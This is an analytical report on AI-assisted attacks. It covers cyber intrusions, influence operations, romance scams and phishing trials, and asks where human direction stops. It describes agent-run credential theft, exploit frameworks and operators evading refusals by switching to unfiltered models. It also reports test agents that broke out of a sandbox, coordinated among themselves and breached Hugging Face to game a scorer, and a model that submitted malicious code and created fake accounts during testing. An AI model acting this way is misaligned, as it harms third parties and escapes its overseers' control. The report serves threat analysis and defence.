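Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, describes the fastest case, for which Google is the only first-hand source. An attacker, apparently after money, planned, built and ran a mass theft of credentials from inside another organisation's cloud infrastructure in less than six hours. The attacker supplied a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instruction files, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Agents then managed the scanning, fixed errors as they arose, changed the internet addresses the traffic came from and collected thousands of credentials belonging to third parties.

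News accounts differ on how the attack began. ITPro writes that the attackers used agents to compromise the cloud infrastructure. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker broke in first and assembled the agents afterwards. If SiliconANGLE's account is right, a person may have carried out the break-in that everything else depended on, and the six hours cover only the part that was easiest to automate.

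The man whose sessions OALABS recovered broke into at least 14 companies. He often gave "only vague, low-skill prompts" and let Claude fill in the gaps, according to researchers quoted by Help Net Security. BGR gives "recon this" as an example. Claude researched exposed services, looked for flaws, wrote the code to exploit them and checked that the access worked. OpenAI's agent Codex had a smaller part in research, report review and sorting through compromised machines, according to VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*.

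*BOSSAI*, a November 2026 report by the security company Acronis, describes one operator in Taiwan who ran twelve agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. Acronis is the only source for this case. It confirmed breaches at universities and emergency-service providers, including the theft of medical and personal data. Commercial models helped the operator build the system but repeatedly refused to look for flaws or exploit them, so the operator switched to less effective local models with their refusals removed. The operator had also told the agents not to ask questions.

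The table shows who made the main decisions and who carried out the work in each operation. "Unclear" means the public accounts don't settle the matter.

| Operation | Choosing victims | Breaking in | Inside the network, including exfiltration | Reviewing results | Using results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 (Russian espionage) | Operators; AI compiled some lists | Agents ran the phishing; operators edited instructions | Agents under direction; some jobs unattended | AI sorted the data; extent of human review unclear | Unclear |
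| GTG-50014 (extortion) | Operators set goals; stolen credentials often determined the victim | Scripts found credentials; operators and agents used them | Mostly agents | Automated tests; agents wrote summaries | Operators |
| GTG-10007 (Chinese-speaking espionage) | Operators set sectors; agents widened the list | Agents, with operators joining in | Operators with an AI assistant | Agents scored documents; operators read output | Unclear |
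| GTG-50020 (theft from AI companies) | Operator | Agents | Unclear | Workflow retested findings and wrote a report | Operator |
| GTG-50029 (hacktivism) | Hacktivist | Hacktivist and agents | Hacktivist and agents | Agents checked findings | Hacktivist |
| Google's six-hour case | Unclear; agents scanned widely | First break-in unclear; agents did the rest | Agents harvested credentials | Unclear | Unclear |
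| 14 companies | Attacker gave brief prompts; exact choice unclear | Mostly Claude | Mostly Claude | Claude checked access and wrote reports | Attacker, with some advice from Claude |
| BOSSAI | Operator set the task; agents excluded some targets | Agents | Agents | Operator, overloaded with data | Unclear |

In Anthropic's accounts of its five cases, people mostly set up the operations and used the results. In between, they stepped in when they wanted to. The accounts describe no fixed approval gates like the three in the 2025 espionage campaign.

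### Choosing the victim

Anthropic's conclusion fits operators who wanted something from a particular victim, since an arbitrary list of vulnerable companies would have been of little use to them. The Russian group targeted Ukrainian officials and drone technology, and the hacktivist targeted a political movement. GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies in four days because the operator wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but never got it.

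GTG-10007's search for exposed systems is a clear exception. The operators gave it the sectors that interested them, but each round's findings added targets for the next. After a few rounds, the list could include organisations that nobody in the group had thought of. People still chose the targets for manual intrusion, but they no longer chose every organisation that was searched.

Agents also widened their reach in a July 2026 campaign against Taiwan's government, which the security company Dream reported. They started from one government portal and mapped 21 connected systems, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. This is weaker evidence than GTG-10007's workflow, which could add new victims, because exploring the systems connected to a chosen victim is an ordinary part of an intrusion.

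It is hard to say that anyone chose some of the ShinyHunters group's victims. The operator who searched 1.8 million apps chose a way of finding credentials, and companies became candidates if their developers had been careless. The software provider's 200 customers became victims because of where they bought their software. A conventional program did the searching in the first case, so a person can give up the choice of victim without handing it to a model.

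BOSSAI's agents instead shortened the target list. They skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope, although Acronis considered it a potentially lucrative target. The operator had asked not to be disturbed, so nobody corrected them. Dropping a target on their own judgement was as much a choice of victims as adding one would have been.

Operators in these cases usually still chose the aim and the type of victim. They often let the agent choose the specific organisation, especially when one would do as well as another.

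### Reviewing the results

In the 2025 espionage campaign, the operators had to check Claude's findings themselves. Several of the 2026 operators used software to do this. GTG-50020's workflow retested each finding before it went into the report. The ShinyHunters group tested stolen keys in batches and graded them by resale value. Google also found an exposed server with a platform called Recon, which could organise and validate more than 23,800 stolen secrets, according to the security news site CyberInsider.

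The Taiwan campaign apparently went furthest in handing decisions to agents. A finding counted as confirmed only after six rounds of verification inside the system, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. BrainCap's *The synthetic employee on your network* says this was needed because the agents tended to drift and report false positives, and notes that the final summary still listed seven. Dream's account needs some caution. TechRadar's *World first autonomous end to end AI attack against Taiwan* points out that Dream published no indicators of compromise and no confirmation from the victim, and that its summary says backdoors were installed, while its detailed account says the attempt was blocked.

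Checking whether something works is easy to automate. A password either opens an account or it doesn't, and a program can test it faster than a person can. Judging whether a document is worth having is harder to automate because the answer depends on what the operator wants, but agents have taken over part of that too. GTG-10007's system summarised the documents it had collected, scored them and delivered digests, and the Russian group had AI organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A person who reads only the highest-scoring items still reviews the results, but only those the model has selected.

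Attackers who keep the review for themselves may also be unable to do it. Acronis found that BOSSAI's agents made frequent mistakes and at times produced more data than one operator could handle. Anthropic's case studies don't show that the review happened before the data left the victim's network, or that the operators had time to do it properly.

### Using what was stolen

The evidence is better for the last of the three decisions, what to do with the stolen data. A member of the ShinyHunters group posted stolen material on a public website to press the victim for a ransom. GTG-50020 sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data, either from the victim or from buyers. The hacktivist published what they had taken. No agent in these accounts decided by itself to blackmail a company or sell its data.

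People kept the final decision about money, but some of them relied on a model when they made it. In the extortion case of August 2025, Claude helped to set ransom demands and word the threats. In the later 14-company case, Claude's reports on compromised machines included notes on how to make money from them, according to the news aggregator HEAL Security. The attacker in that case also tried to steal about $4 million in cryptocurrency, BGR reports.

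Ordinary software can also do the selling. One ShinyHunters operator ran an online shop for stolen payment-card records, which customers reached through the messaging service Telegram. The operator decided to sell card records and built the shop, but presumably nobody had to approve each sale, since Anthropic calls it an "autoshop".

There is no comparable evidence for the espionage groups, because Anthropic doesn't say who received the documents or what they did with them. Its conclusion about monetisation therefore rests on the criminal cases, and much of the bargaining in those cases would have happened where Anthropic couldn't see it.

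### Why people keep these decisions

Anthropic says that people keep the decisions that matter most to them, and the differences between the cases support this. Spies and the hacktivist cared who the victims were, and they chose them. The ShinyHunters operators could make money from many companies, and the available credentials largely determined which ones they attacked. If people kept target selection out of habit, or because the technology could not do it, their control over it would be less likely to vary with their aims.

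Choosing a target also takes little time. If an operator already knows which company to attack, delegating the choice saves only the few seconds it takes to type the company's name into a file, whereas having an agent scan thousands of machines saves days of work. Delegating the choice saves more time when the operator needs hundreds of victims, and that is when the widening lists and the mass searches appear.

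Attackers review model output partly because they don't trust it, but that doesn't explain why a person has to do the review, since GTG-50020 and the Taiwan attackers used automatic checks. If unreliable output is the main reason for human review, people will probably do less of it as models and tests improve. Distrust also doesn't always make attackers cautious. BOSSAI's operator delegated a great deal even though the models were bad at the job.

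Refusals may also explain why people kept some decisions. HEAL Security reports that in the 14-company case, most of Claude's refusals came when the attacker asked explicitly how to make money from the break-ins or targeted individuals and families. Claude accepted most of the technical work, which the attacker presented as an authorised test. A person may have kept some of the decisions about money because the model wouldn't help with them. But BOSSAI's operator met refusals at the break-in stage and switched to other models, so a refusal doesn't necessarily return the work to a person.

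Criminals may keep the ransom negotiations for themselves because an agent could accept too little money or give away the operator's identity. But none of these accounts quotes an operator giving this reason, and many of the operators were careless about their own security. One ShinyHunters operator exposed a server address and several access tokens for the group's own Telegram bots. This carelessness doesn't rule out risk as the reason, because the operators may have misjudged the danger.

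Habit is also hard to test. GTG-50020 applied methods from earlier attacks on hotel-booking platforms to AI companies, and data thieves were extorting victims and reselling access long before they had agents. People who already know how to sell stolen data may see no need to change that part of the business. The records would look the same if they had deliberately kept control of the money. The differences between operators are stronger evidence for value than these cases offer for habit or risk.

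### Autonomy and harm

Anthropic adds that autonomy and harm are "separate axes". More autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but the severity of an attack also depends on whom it hits and what the attacker takes. The company says a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. It doesn't identify them, so readers can only test the claim against the details of the cases.

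GTG-10007 gives the clearest comparison because the same group worked with different degrees of autonomy, and its less autonomous work did more direct damage. Its thirteen collection agents ran with no human in the loop and downloaded material that was already public. People took a more active part in its intrusions, in which the group stole students' personal data from an education company and gained the ability to alter a retailer's live systems.

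The Russian group's attacks also support this, though less clearly. Anthropic rates the group's directed intrusions as moderately autonomous, yet the group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African authority and took over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. BOSSAI's agents had much more freedom and attacked hundreds of organisations, but Acronis confirmed breaches only at universities and emergency services. Those breaches exposed medical data, so these highly autonomous attacks were harmful even though they used weak models.

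The ShinyHunters case shows why the axes are not independent in practice. Agents did nearly all of the work of stealing tokens from more than 40 companies, in one of the larger thefts in the report. A person working by hand could have done the same damage to any one of those companies, but probably not to all of them in 34 hours. Anthropic argues that agents lower the cost of an attack and leave the possible gain about the same, so victims who were once not worth the trouble become profitable. There may then be many more attacks, even if the average attack gets no worse.

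Anthropic's *Attack navigator* describes a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines separate assessments of the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. The separate parts are more useful here than the total, since a dangerous attacker could receive a high total despite using the model only a little.

Agents helped the hacktivist do work that would once have needed a team. But much of the harm came from the hacktivist's goal, which was to let strangers look people up by name because of their politics.

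## Has any attack run without human direction?

All the operators described so far gave their agents an aim before letting them attack. But in November 2026 Google reported attackers who broke into organisations with no human in the loop, and four months earlier OpenAI's agents had hacked a company that nobody had told them to target. The phrase "no human in the loop" fits both events because it can mean that nobody acted during the run, that nobody chose the victims, or that nobody wanted an attack at all.

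The furniture thief who left his agent standing instructions did not act during the run, but he had named the victim. Even if he had let the agent choose the victim, he would still have wanted a theft. This differs from an attack that nobody wanted, in which people give an agent some other job and it attacks somebody while doing it.

Reports of attacks that ran by themselves are recent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, said early in the year that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from end to end. In April, Google's Sandra Joyce said that large-scale attacks by agents were not yet common, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*. Some headlines called the July campaign against Taiwan's government fully autonomous, but Google's September report said that the company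 had seen no fully autonomous attack pipeline in use against real targets, as Riley (2026) points out in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. The same report described the theft of credentials in under six hours. Agents had done most of the work in that case, but Google evidently didn't count it as fully autonomous. Google changed its answer on 16 November because of a framework it calls exploit_agent.

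### From a patch to a break-in

Google found exploit_agent on an exposed staging server, a machine where attackers keep their tools and stolen data. Google is the only first-hand source for the case.

The framework used software patches to find flaws it could attack. When a software maker publishes a patch, anyone can compare the new code with the old, and the difference points to the flaw. Sites that have not installed the patch are still vulnerable. By Riley's account, exploit_agent made this comparison continuously for popular web applications, using several language models, some of them hosted locally. Once the models had identified a likely flaw and drafted an exploit, the framework ran it without approval or further instructions, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026). Google thinks attackers may find this more efficient than hunting for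 unknown flaws, since a patch limits the code they have to examine.

People had still settled a good deal before the first exploit ran:

- Somebody installed the framework and configured it. The configuration file contains an instruction in Russian to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat".
- Somebody supplied the accounts or keys for the outside models, however they came by them.
- Somebody decided what kind of software to examine. One item was Spectra, an extension for websites built with WordPress, though Lazzaroni (2026), in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*, cautions that this doesn't prove Spectra had an exploitable flaw.
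- Somebody may have picked the victims. Data on the server suggest that the operator was most interested in French media, entertainment and education sites.
- Somebody had plans for the access. The server held scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which let an intruder return to a hacked website. One script deleted the webshells of rival attackers.

The French pattern is the least certain evidence of a human purpose. It could come from a list of targets or from where the exploits happened to work. The scripts are better evidence, because an attacker who removes rivals wants to keep the access for himself. It is unclear what he then did with that access.

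The instruction about the keys is oddly worded, like something a coding assistant would write to a user who had been pasting passwords into the conversation. If a coding assistant did write it, a model helped build the framework as well as run it, but this is a guess based on one line.

### How much of the attack Google described

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that AI ran the attack with no human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion". The Google statement Otto quotes is narrower, saying that attackers could "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" with nobody in the loop. Those two steps take an attacker from a published patch into somebody's website. Exploring the victim's network, copying data and using it come later. The server had scripts for some of that work, but it isn't clear whether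 the framework or a person started them.

Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, made the same distinction in an interview with Information Age. She said Google had for the first time seen an attacker use language models to find a flaw, write the exploit and use it to get into organisations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was even more cautious, describing a system set up to go from a published fix to an attempted break-in "without a person steering each step".

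Costello's "set up" is a useful qualification, because the lack of approval gates shows only that nobody had to act during a run, not that nobody did. The operator might have watched the output, or stopped the framework and restarted it with different settings, and the files on a server would not necessarily show this. His "attempted" is useful too. The stolen data show that somebody broke in somewhere, but the same server held tools for guessing passwords, so exploit_agent may not have been responsible for every break-in. Google named no victims, and Lazzaroni notes that it did not confirm a breach of all the French targets. Outsiders have only Google's word that the framework itself broke into organisations.

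Google's publicity described the findings more loosely than its analysts did. The title of the full report from Google Threat Intelligence Group refers to agentic activity that "crosses a significant threshold", which is vague but defensible. A shorter post from the same group, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), introduces the findings as a shift "to autonomous attacks" and recommends Google's own AI defence product in the same sentence. Google sells protection against autonomous attacks, so it has an interest in saying they have arrived. That is a reason to rely on its narrower wording, which still describes something new.

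The narrower claim is also technically plausible, because software can test an exploit as easily as it can test a stolen password. A failed attempt matters little to the attacker when thousands of other sites run the same software. Failures are probably common. After the makers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Otto reports that most did not work and were probably AI-generated. Google also says that frameworks running without restraint leave conspicuous traces that make them easier to detect. The espionage group of 2025 had reason to check Claude's work before each risky step because it wanted to stay inside particular organisations, but an attacker who will take any unpatched website can skip those checks.

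Speed can rule out some kinds of supervision. In October Google's incident-response unit, Mandiant, described another attack platform, ARTEX, whose agents generated 27 events in 23 seconds while testing their permissions in a victim's cloud account. Lazzaroni adds that in one campaign the attackers got deep into a network in fifteen minutes. People can't approve actions one by one at that rate, but someone could still have approved the whole burst beforehand or read the results before the next one, so speed doesn't rule out human approval between stages.

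### When the software finds the victims

The operator of exploit_agent may have had a list of French websites. Other attackers clearly let software select their targets. In August 2026 an attacker exploited flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, and hit hundreds of organisations. Language models tested the flaws and compiled the lists of targets, according to Information Age. The attacker had chosen the product, and any organisation running a vulnerable copy was a potential target.

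An agent that the security company Symantec described in October goes further in its design. Symantec is the only source for it. In the summer of 2026, the company's honeypot, a decoy that poses as an unprotected AI service on the internet, captured the agent's full instructions. The agent was looking for such services because it used other people's models for its reasoning, a practice known as LLMjacking.

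Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that the instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. They came with about 74 tools for jobs such as scanning the whole internet, breaking into common web software, stealing databases and managing networks of infected machines. The agent was also meant to install cryptocurrency miners, which use a victim's computer to earn money, and to reinfect cleaned machines. Symantec described the operator's part as giving the model a goal and letting it work.

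As designed, the attack would not need a person to choose the victims or act during the run. But the operator had already decided to steal computing power and credentials, selected the tools, and written a cover story that presented the theft as ordinary software development. Someone also chose the number 100,000. These decisions served as standing instructions with a very wide scope.

However, Symantec saw only what the agent was supposed to do, not how far it got, because the honeypot did not run the attacker's tools. The limit of 100,000 actions doesn't show that any run lasted that long, or that the agent would have stayed on course if one had. The honeypot also recorded more than 127,000 outside requests, but that count covers all the traffic it received, from tens of thousands of addresses, so it doesn't measure this agent's activity.

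Stolen access to models might make long unsupervised runs more common, because an operator who leaves someone else with the bill has no financial motive to stop an agent that is getting nowhere. Mandiant has seen intruders run up more than $100,000 in a day on hijacked accounts, according to Lazzaroni.

*Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September 2026 that an autonomous agent had scanned a Spanish company for flaws and then accessed files and data. An investigation was still under way. The case may belong here as well, but it can't support any of the three claims until investigators establish who started the agent and with what orders.

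### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Unlike all of these cases, the breach of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, began with people who did not want to break into anything that wasn't theirs.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. It used ExploitGym, which tests whether models can write exploits for known flaws, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a particular piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking so that it could measure their full ability.

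People had therefore asked the models to hack, but only the programs in the exercises and only inside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began to get around the network controls on 8 July by exploiting an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Once on the internet, they inferred that Hugging Face might host material about the exercises, including solutions. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left in public view, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the company's live systems. They ran code on 41 of the worker processes that handle its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

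METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way, unintended by OpenAI, to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

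Many of the agents had an impossible task, because a mistake in the exercise meant that the flaw they were supposed to use could not be exploited. They looked for a way to trick the automatic scorer instead, and that led to the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the right flags but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them, which would mean they broke into Hugging Face to get past a check that did not exist.

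The agents also organised themselves without being asked to. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others delegated parts of theirs. The 2025 espionage group had spent a great deal of human labour building this kind of orchestration.

METR's account is not wholly independent. Its records came from OpenAI, which could redact the report. There was so much material that METR used AI agents to read much of it, and it describes those agents as often unreliable. But METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for the work, and it wrote its findings without seeing OpenAI's report. Neither account describes anyone at OpenAI directing the agents to target Hugging Face.

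People had chances to intervene earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the package service failed under the agents' activity. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the route the agents had used and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before other agents found a new way through. People were therefore on the loop in the weeks before the attack, because they could have ended the runs, but they did not understand what they were seeing. Nobody intervened during the attack. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

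### A real software project in a British test

In the same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. It had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were turned off. AISI (2026) describes the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and says no harm resulted.

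To test whether the model attacked because it thought the target was part of the exercise, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. When the researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. So a mistake about the target probably doesn't explain the behaviour, although a model may disbelieve what a tester tells it. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, which may explain some of the improvement.

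In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic and the institute are the first-hand sources on the incident, and neither had an obvious reason to make it look worse than it was.

### Why these are not cases of misuse

In a case of misuse, the operator intends the harm. The ShinyHunters group's agents stole access tokens because the people running them wanted the tokens. An agent that follows such orders may also be failing, if its developer trained it to refuse, but it is still carrying out the attack its operator asked for.

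OpenAI's staff and the British testers wanted measurements. OpenAI's agents kept pursuing their assigned goal, a passing score, but abandoned the targets and limits. METR found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. Claude Mythos 5 could also describe an attack of this kind as harmful. The sub-agents in the 2025 espionage campaign saw only fragments of the attack, so they had much less evidence that anything was wrong.

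Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue" for the Hugging Face breach. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, adding that the agent had basically cheated. He is right that the agents had not acquired a purpose of their own. But their orders did not include Hugging Face, and cheating means breaking the rules of a task, so his description also faults the agents' behavior.

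An earlier episode makes it harder to explain a model's hacking as the expected result of telling it to hack and removing its safeguards. On 8 May, in a training run at OpenAI, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that relied on online files it could not reach. Nobody had mentioned hacking, but the agent tried to break into the package service to get the files because the task was otherwise impossible. The attempt failed.

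To the victim, the two kinds of attack can look identical. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it attributed the attack to an agent system whose language model was "still not known" (Willison, 2026). For five days, readers of the disclosure could reasonably have assumed that a criminal or a spy was behind the attack. Only OpenAI's records of what it had asked the agents to do could show otherwise. The reverse problem will arise if an attacker caught using an agent claims that the agent exceeded its orders.

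The people involved may still be at fault even if the breach was a failure of the agents' conduct. OpenAI chose to run the tests with the filters off, built a sandbox that leaked, and let a run continue after a warning. A court may decide whether this was negligent, since California has sued OpenAI over what CyberScoop called the agents' "summer hacking spree".

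## Where does human direction stop in influence campaigns, fraud and surveillance?

Software can check much of an intruder's work, such as whether a stolen password opens an account, but it can't check as quickly whether a propagandist's article persuades anyone or whether a police file describes the right person. The last step also differs, since an influence campaign ends with publication, a fraud with a payment, and surveillance with somebody acting on a name.

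AI developers are again the main sources. They can see an operation while people are building it, but Anthropic writes that it can no longer see influence campaigns once they go live. Most of these accounts are weakest on what happened afterwards to the articles, the victims and the files.

### A radio station and seventy false news sites

A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce material for a local station, Radio Lengo Songo. Anthropic tracks the operation as GTG-04001 and believes the operator was the local media coordinator for Politology, an influence branch of the Wagner mercenary group. The operator supplied the topics and the talking points, which favoured Russia and attacked France, and Claude turned them into scripts, posts, graphics and briefings. The reused templates suggest that people had done most of the planning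 before prompting Claude.

Claude also helped to manage the station's staff. It wrote contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and drew up criteria for scoring employees' articles. People decided what counted as good work and scored the articles, and Claude then advised them, at their request, on whom to keep and whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was politically weighted, the operator relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and carried on. Claude refused to name real individuals as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to target them, and the operator switched to anonymous sources.

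The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip and separately confirmed who was involved. The evidence of how those people used Claude comes only from Anthropic's records.

The GTG-54002 network needed far less human direction per article. Anthropic traced it to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, which filled about 70 false news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Every prompt specified the same structure, with exact character limits and three or four links to other pages. The output was in a format that other software could read, so the agency could publish articles without anyone copying and pasting them. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes.

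It is harder to say who chose the politics. Anthropic believes the network took whichever side suited the paying customer, and the network sometimes rewrote one story with opposite slants for different audiences. The customers may have set the aim, with the agency turning it into templates and Claude writing the text. But Anthropic could not identify the customers, so its account does not show who set the aim.

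Claude wrote the articles but had little autonomy. The pipeline prompted it for text in a fixed form and passed the output on, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the model chose what to do next. A campaign can apparently run without a human in the loop even when the model is not acting as an agent.

Human effort seems to have mattered more for reaching an audience. Anthropic rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on one platform) to six. The radio operation scored four because it had a station, Telegram channels and friendly local outlets. The 70 sites scored two and drew little response. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) similarly found that some posts from one model-written batch got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, probably because some of the accounts posting them were more popular.

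The same report describes a Chinese effort to silence critics, which involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. One participant asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the user's later status reports suggest the group went ahead without it.

### Direction given once

An operator who works by prompting has to say each time what the text is for. Several groups in Anthropic's report avoided this by writing their aims into files that the model received in session after session. These files are standing instructions, like the furniture thief's, but they set out a political line rather than naming a victim.

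One operator, whom Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, used a master doctrine file to give Claude the same mission across hundreds of sessions in a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. A group linked to the Iranian opposition movement MEK shared one agent platform among its members. The platform's memory files listed banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection, and one member loaded the movement's founding doctrine for others to reuse. Members could then produce material that followed the group's doctrine and rules without having written them, or perhaps even knowing them well.

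The MEK-linked agent could keep producing content without anyone directing each session, but the group still required approval before publication. Correctors passed content to managers for review, and the group had an approval committee.

A pro-opposition operation in Bangladesh had no such gate, as far as Anthropic describes it. One person ran a script that had Claude write fixed batches of 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image descriptions. After these were converted to video, a second script queued the videos on YouTube at least a month ahead. The operator directed the work through the scripts and a description of the audience, asking for simple stories "so even village people understand". Videos scheduled that far ahead can't respond to current news unless the operator steps back in.

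### Who talks and who takes the money

"Date Bait" is OpenAI's name for a romance scam that very likely ran from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. OpenAI is the only source for the case, and it based its estimate of hundreds of victims a month mostly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT.

The scammers chose a type of victim by buying social media advertisements aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man who clicked what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram. There, human operators wrote some replies with ChatGPT, and others were automated. Once the man trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to pay for a series of tasks.

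At the end, the scammers invented fees to get one last large payment from their target, which they called the "kill", and then blocked him. ChatGPT's daily reports listed a "kill" value for each man, but the scammers had calculated the values. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network in which people, some of them possibly trafficked, used ChatGPT to write to their targets and told the targets to make deposits.

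The handover to a senior person near the end predates the use of AI. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built their trust, mostly from scripts. They then had to pass each victim to senior staff, who took the money. Insiders said that a mistake at this point could waste weeks of preparation. Because the syndicates had already assigned these tasks to different people, a model can replace the junior workers without changing who handles the money. This fits the finding in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that the groups the company banned were adding AI to existing workflows.

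All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, but none described a scam compound that had fully automated the work of gaining victims' trust. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers still cost less than access to a model.

Lack of ability was probably not the obstacle. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners presented as human, one of which was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten people did so for the agent and four for the human. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, the two apps differed, and nobody risked any money, so the result is stronger evidence about building trust than about stealing money.

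Anthropic reports that by April 2026 a Chinese app studio, GTG-15001, had automated conversations on more than 20 dating apps, using Claude to play over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks these personas talked to at least 25,000 users and sent about 2.36 million messages. The operator's prompt set a fixed sequence of conversational stages and told the personas never to admit that they were automated. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

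About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. The studio used them mainly because Claude couldn't appear on a live call. These workers directed very little. Even their messages were partly automated, since another model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one.

Nobody had to ask the victims for money either. Messages used up a quota, and users bought more messages with coins inside the app. A payment system can sell coins unsupervised, just as the ShinyHunters operator's online shop could sell stolen card records. Date Bait's staff, by contrast, had to persuade each man to pay an invented fee and judge how much money he had left.

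### Does a person improve the message?

Researchers can run a controlled test of what a person adds to phishing by sending different versions of an email and counting the clicks. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups.

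| Group | Who prepared the email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Researchers adapted an existing spam email | 12% |
| Human experts | People wrote one email for the whole group | 54% |
| Full automation | AI tool researched each person and wrote the email | 54% |
| Person in the loop | AI tool did the same; a person could correct it | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, one click changes a group's rate by around four percentage points, so the last two rows are effectively equal. The person changed the text of 48% of the emails, usually by a few words, and corrected the background research for 8%. An email with both kinds of correction took 2 minutes 41 seconds of human time, compared with about 34 minutes to do everything by hand. Full automation cost about four cents per email.

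These results are dated. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates, from models that were current in 2024. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Hoxhunt found in its own tests that AI-written phishing went from 31% less effective than that of human experts in 2023 to 24% more effective by March 2025.

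In a much larger trial with a different result, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's awareness training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*). The click rate was 3.9% for generic messages, 10.0% for messages personalised by a model, and 24.2% for messages personalised by people.

The two trials conflict less than they seem to. Heiding's experts wrote one email for everybody, so the automated emails had the advantage of personalization. In the larger trial, people tailored each message, while the automated system used openly available models on local machines and only the first five search results. Czybik and colleagues intended this as a low estimate of what an attacker could do. Their trial had no group in which a person corrected the model's drafts, so it provides no new evidence on the comparison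 most relevant to a human in the loop.

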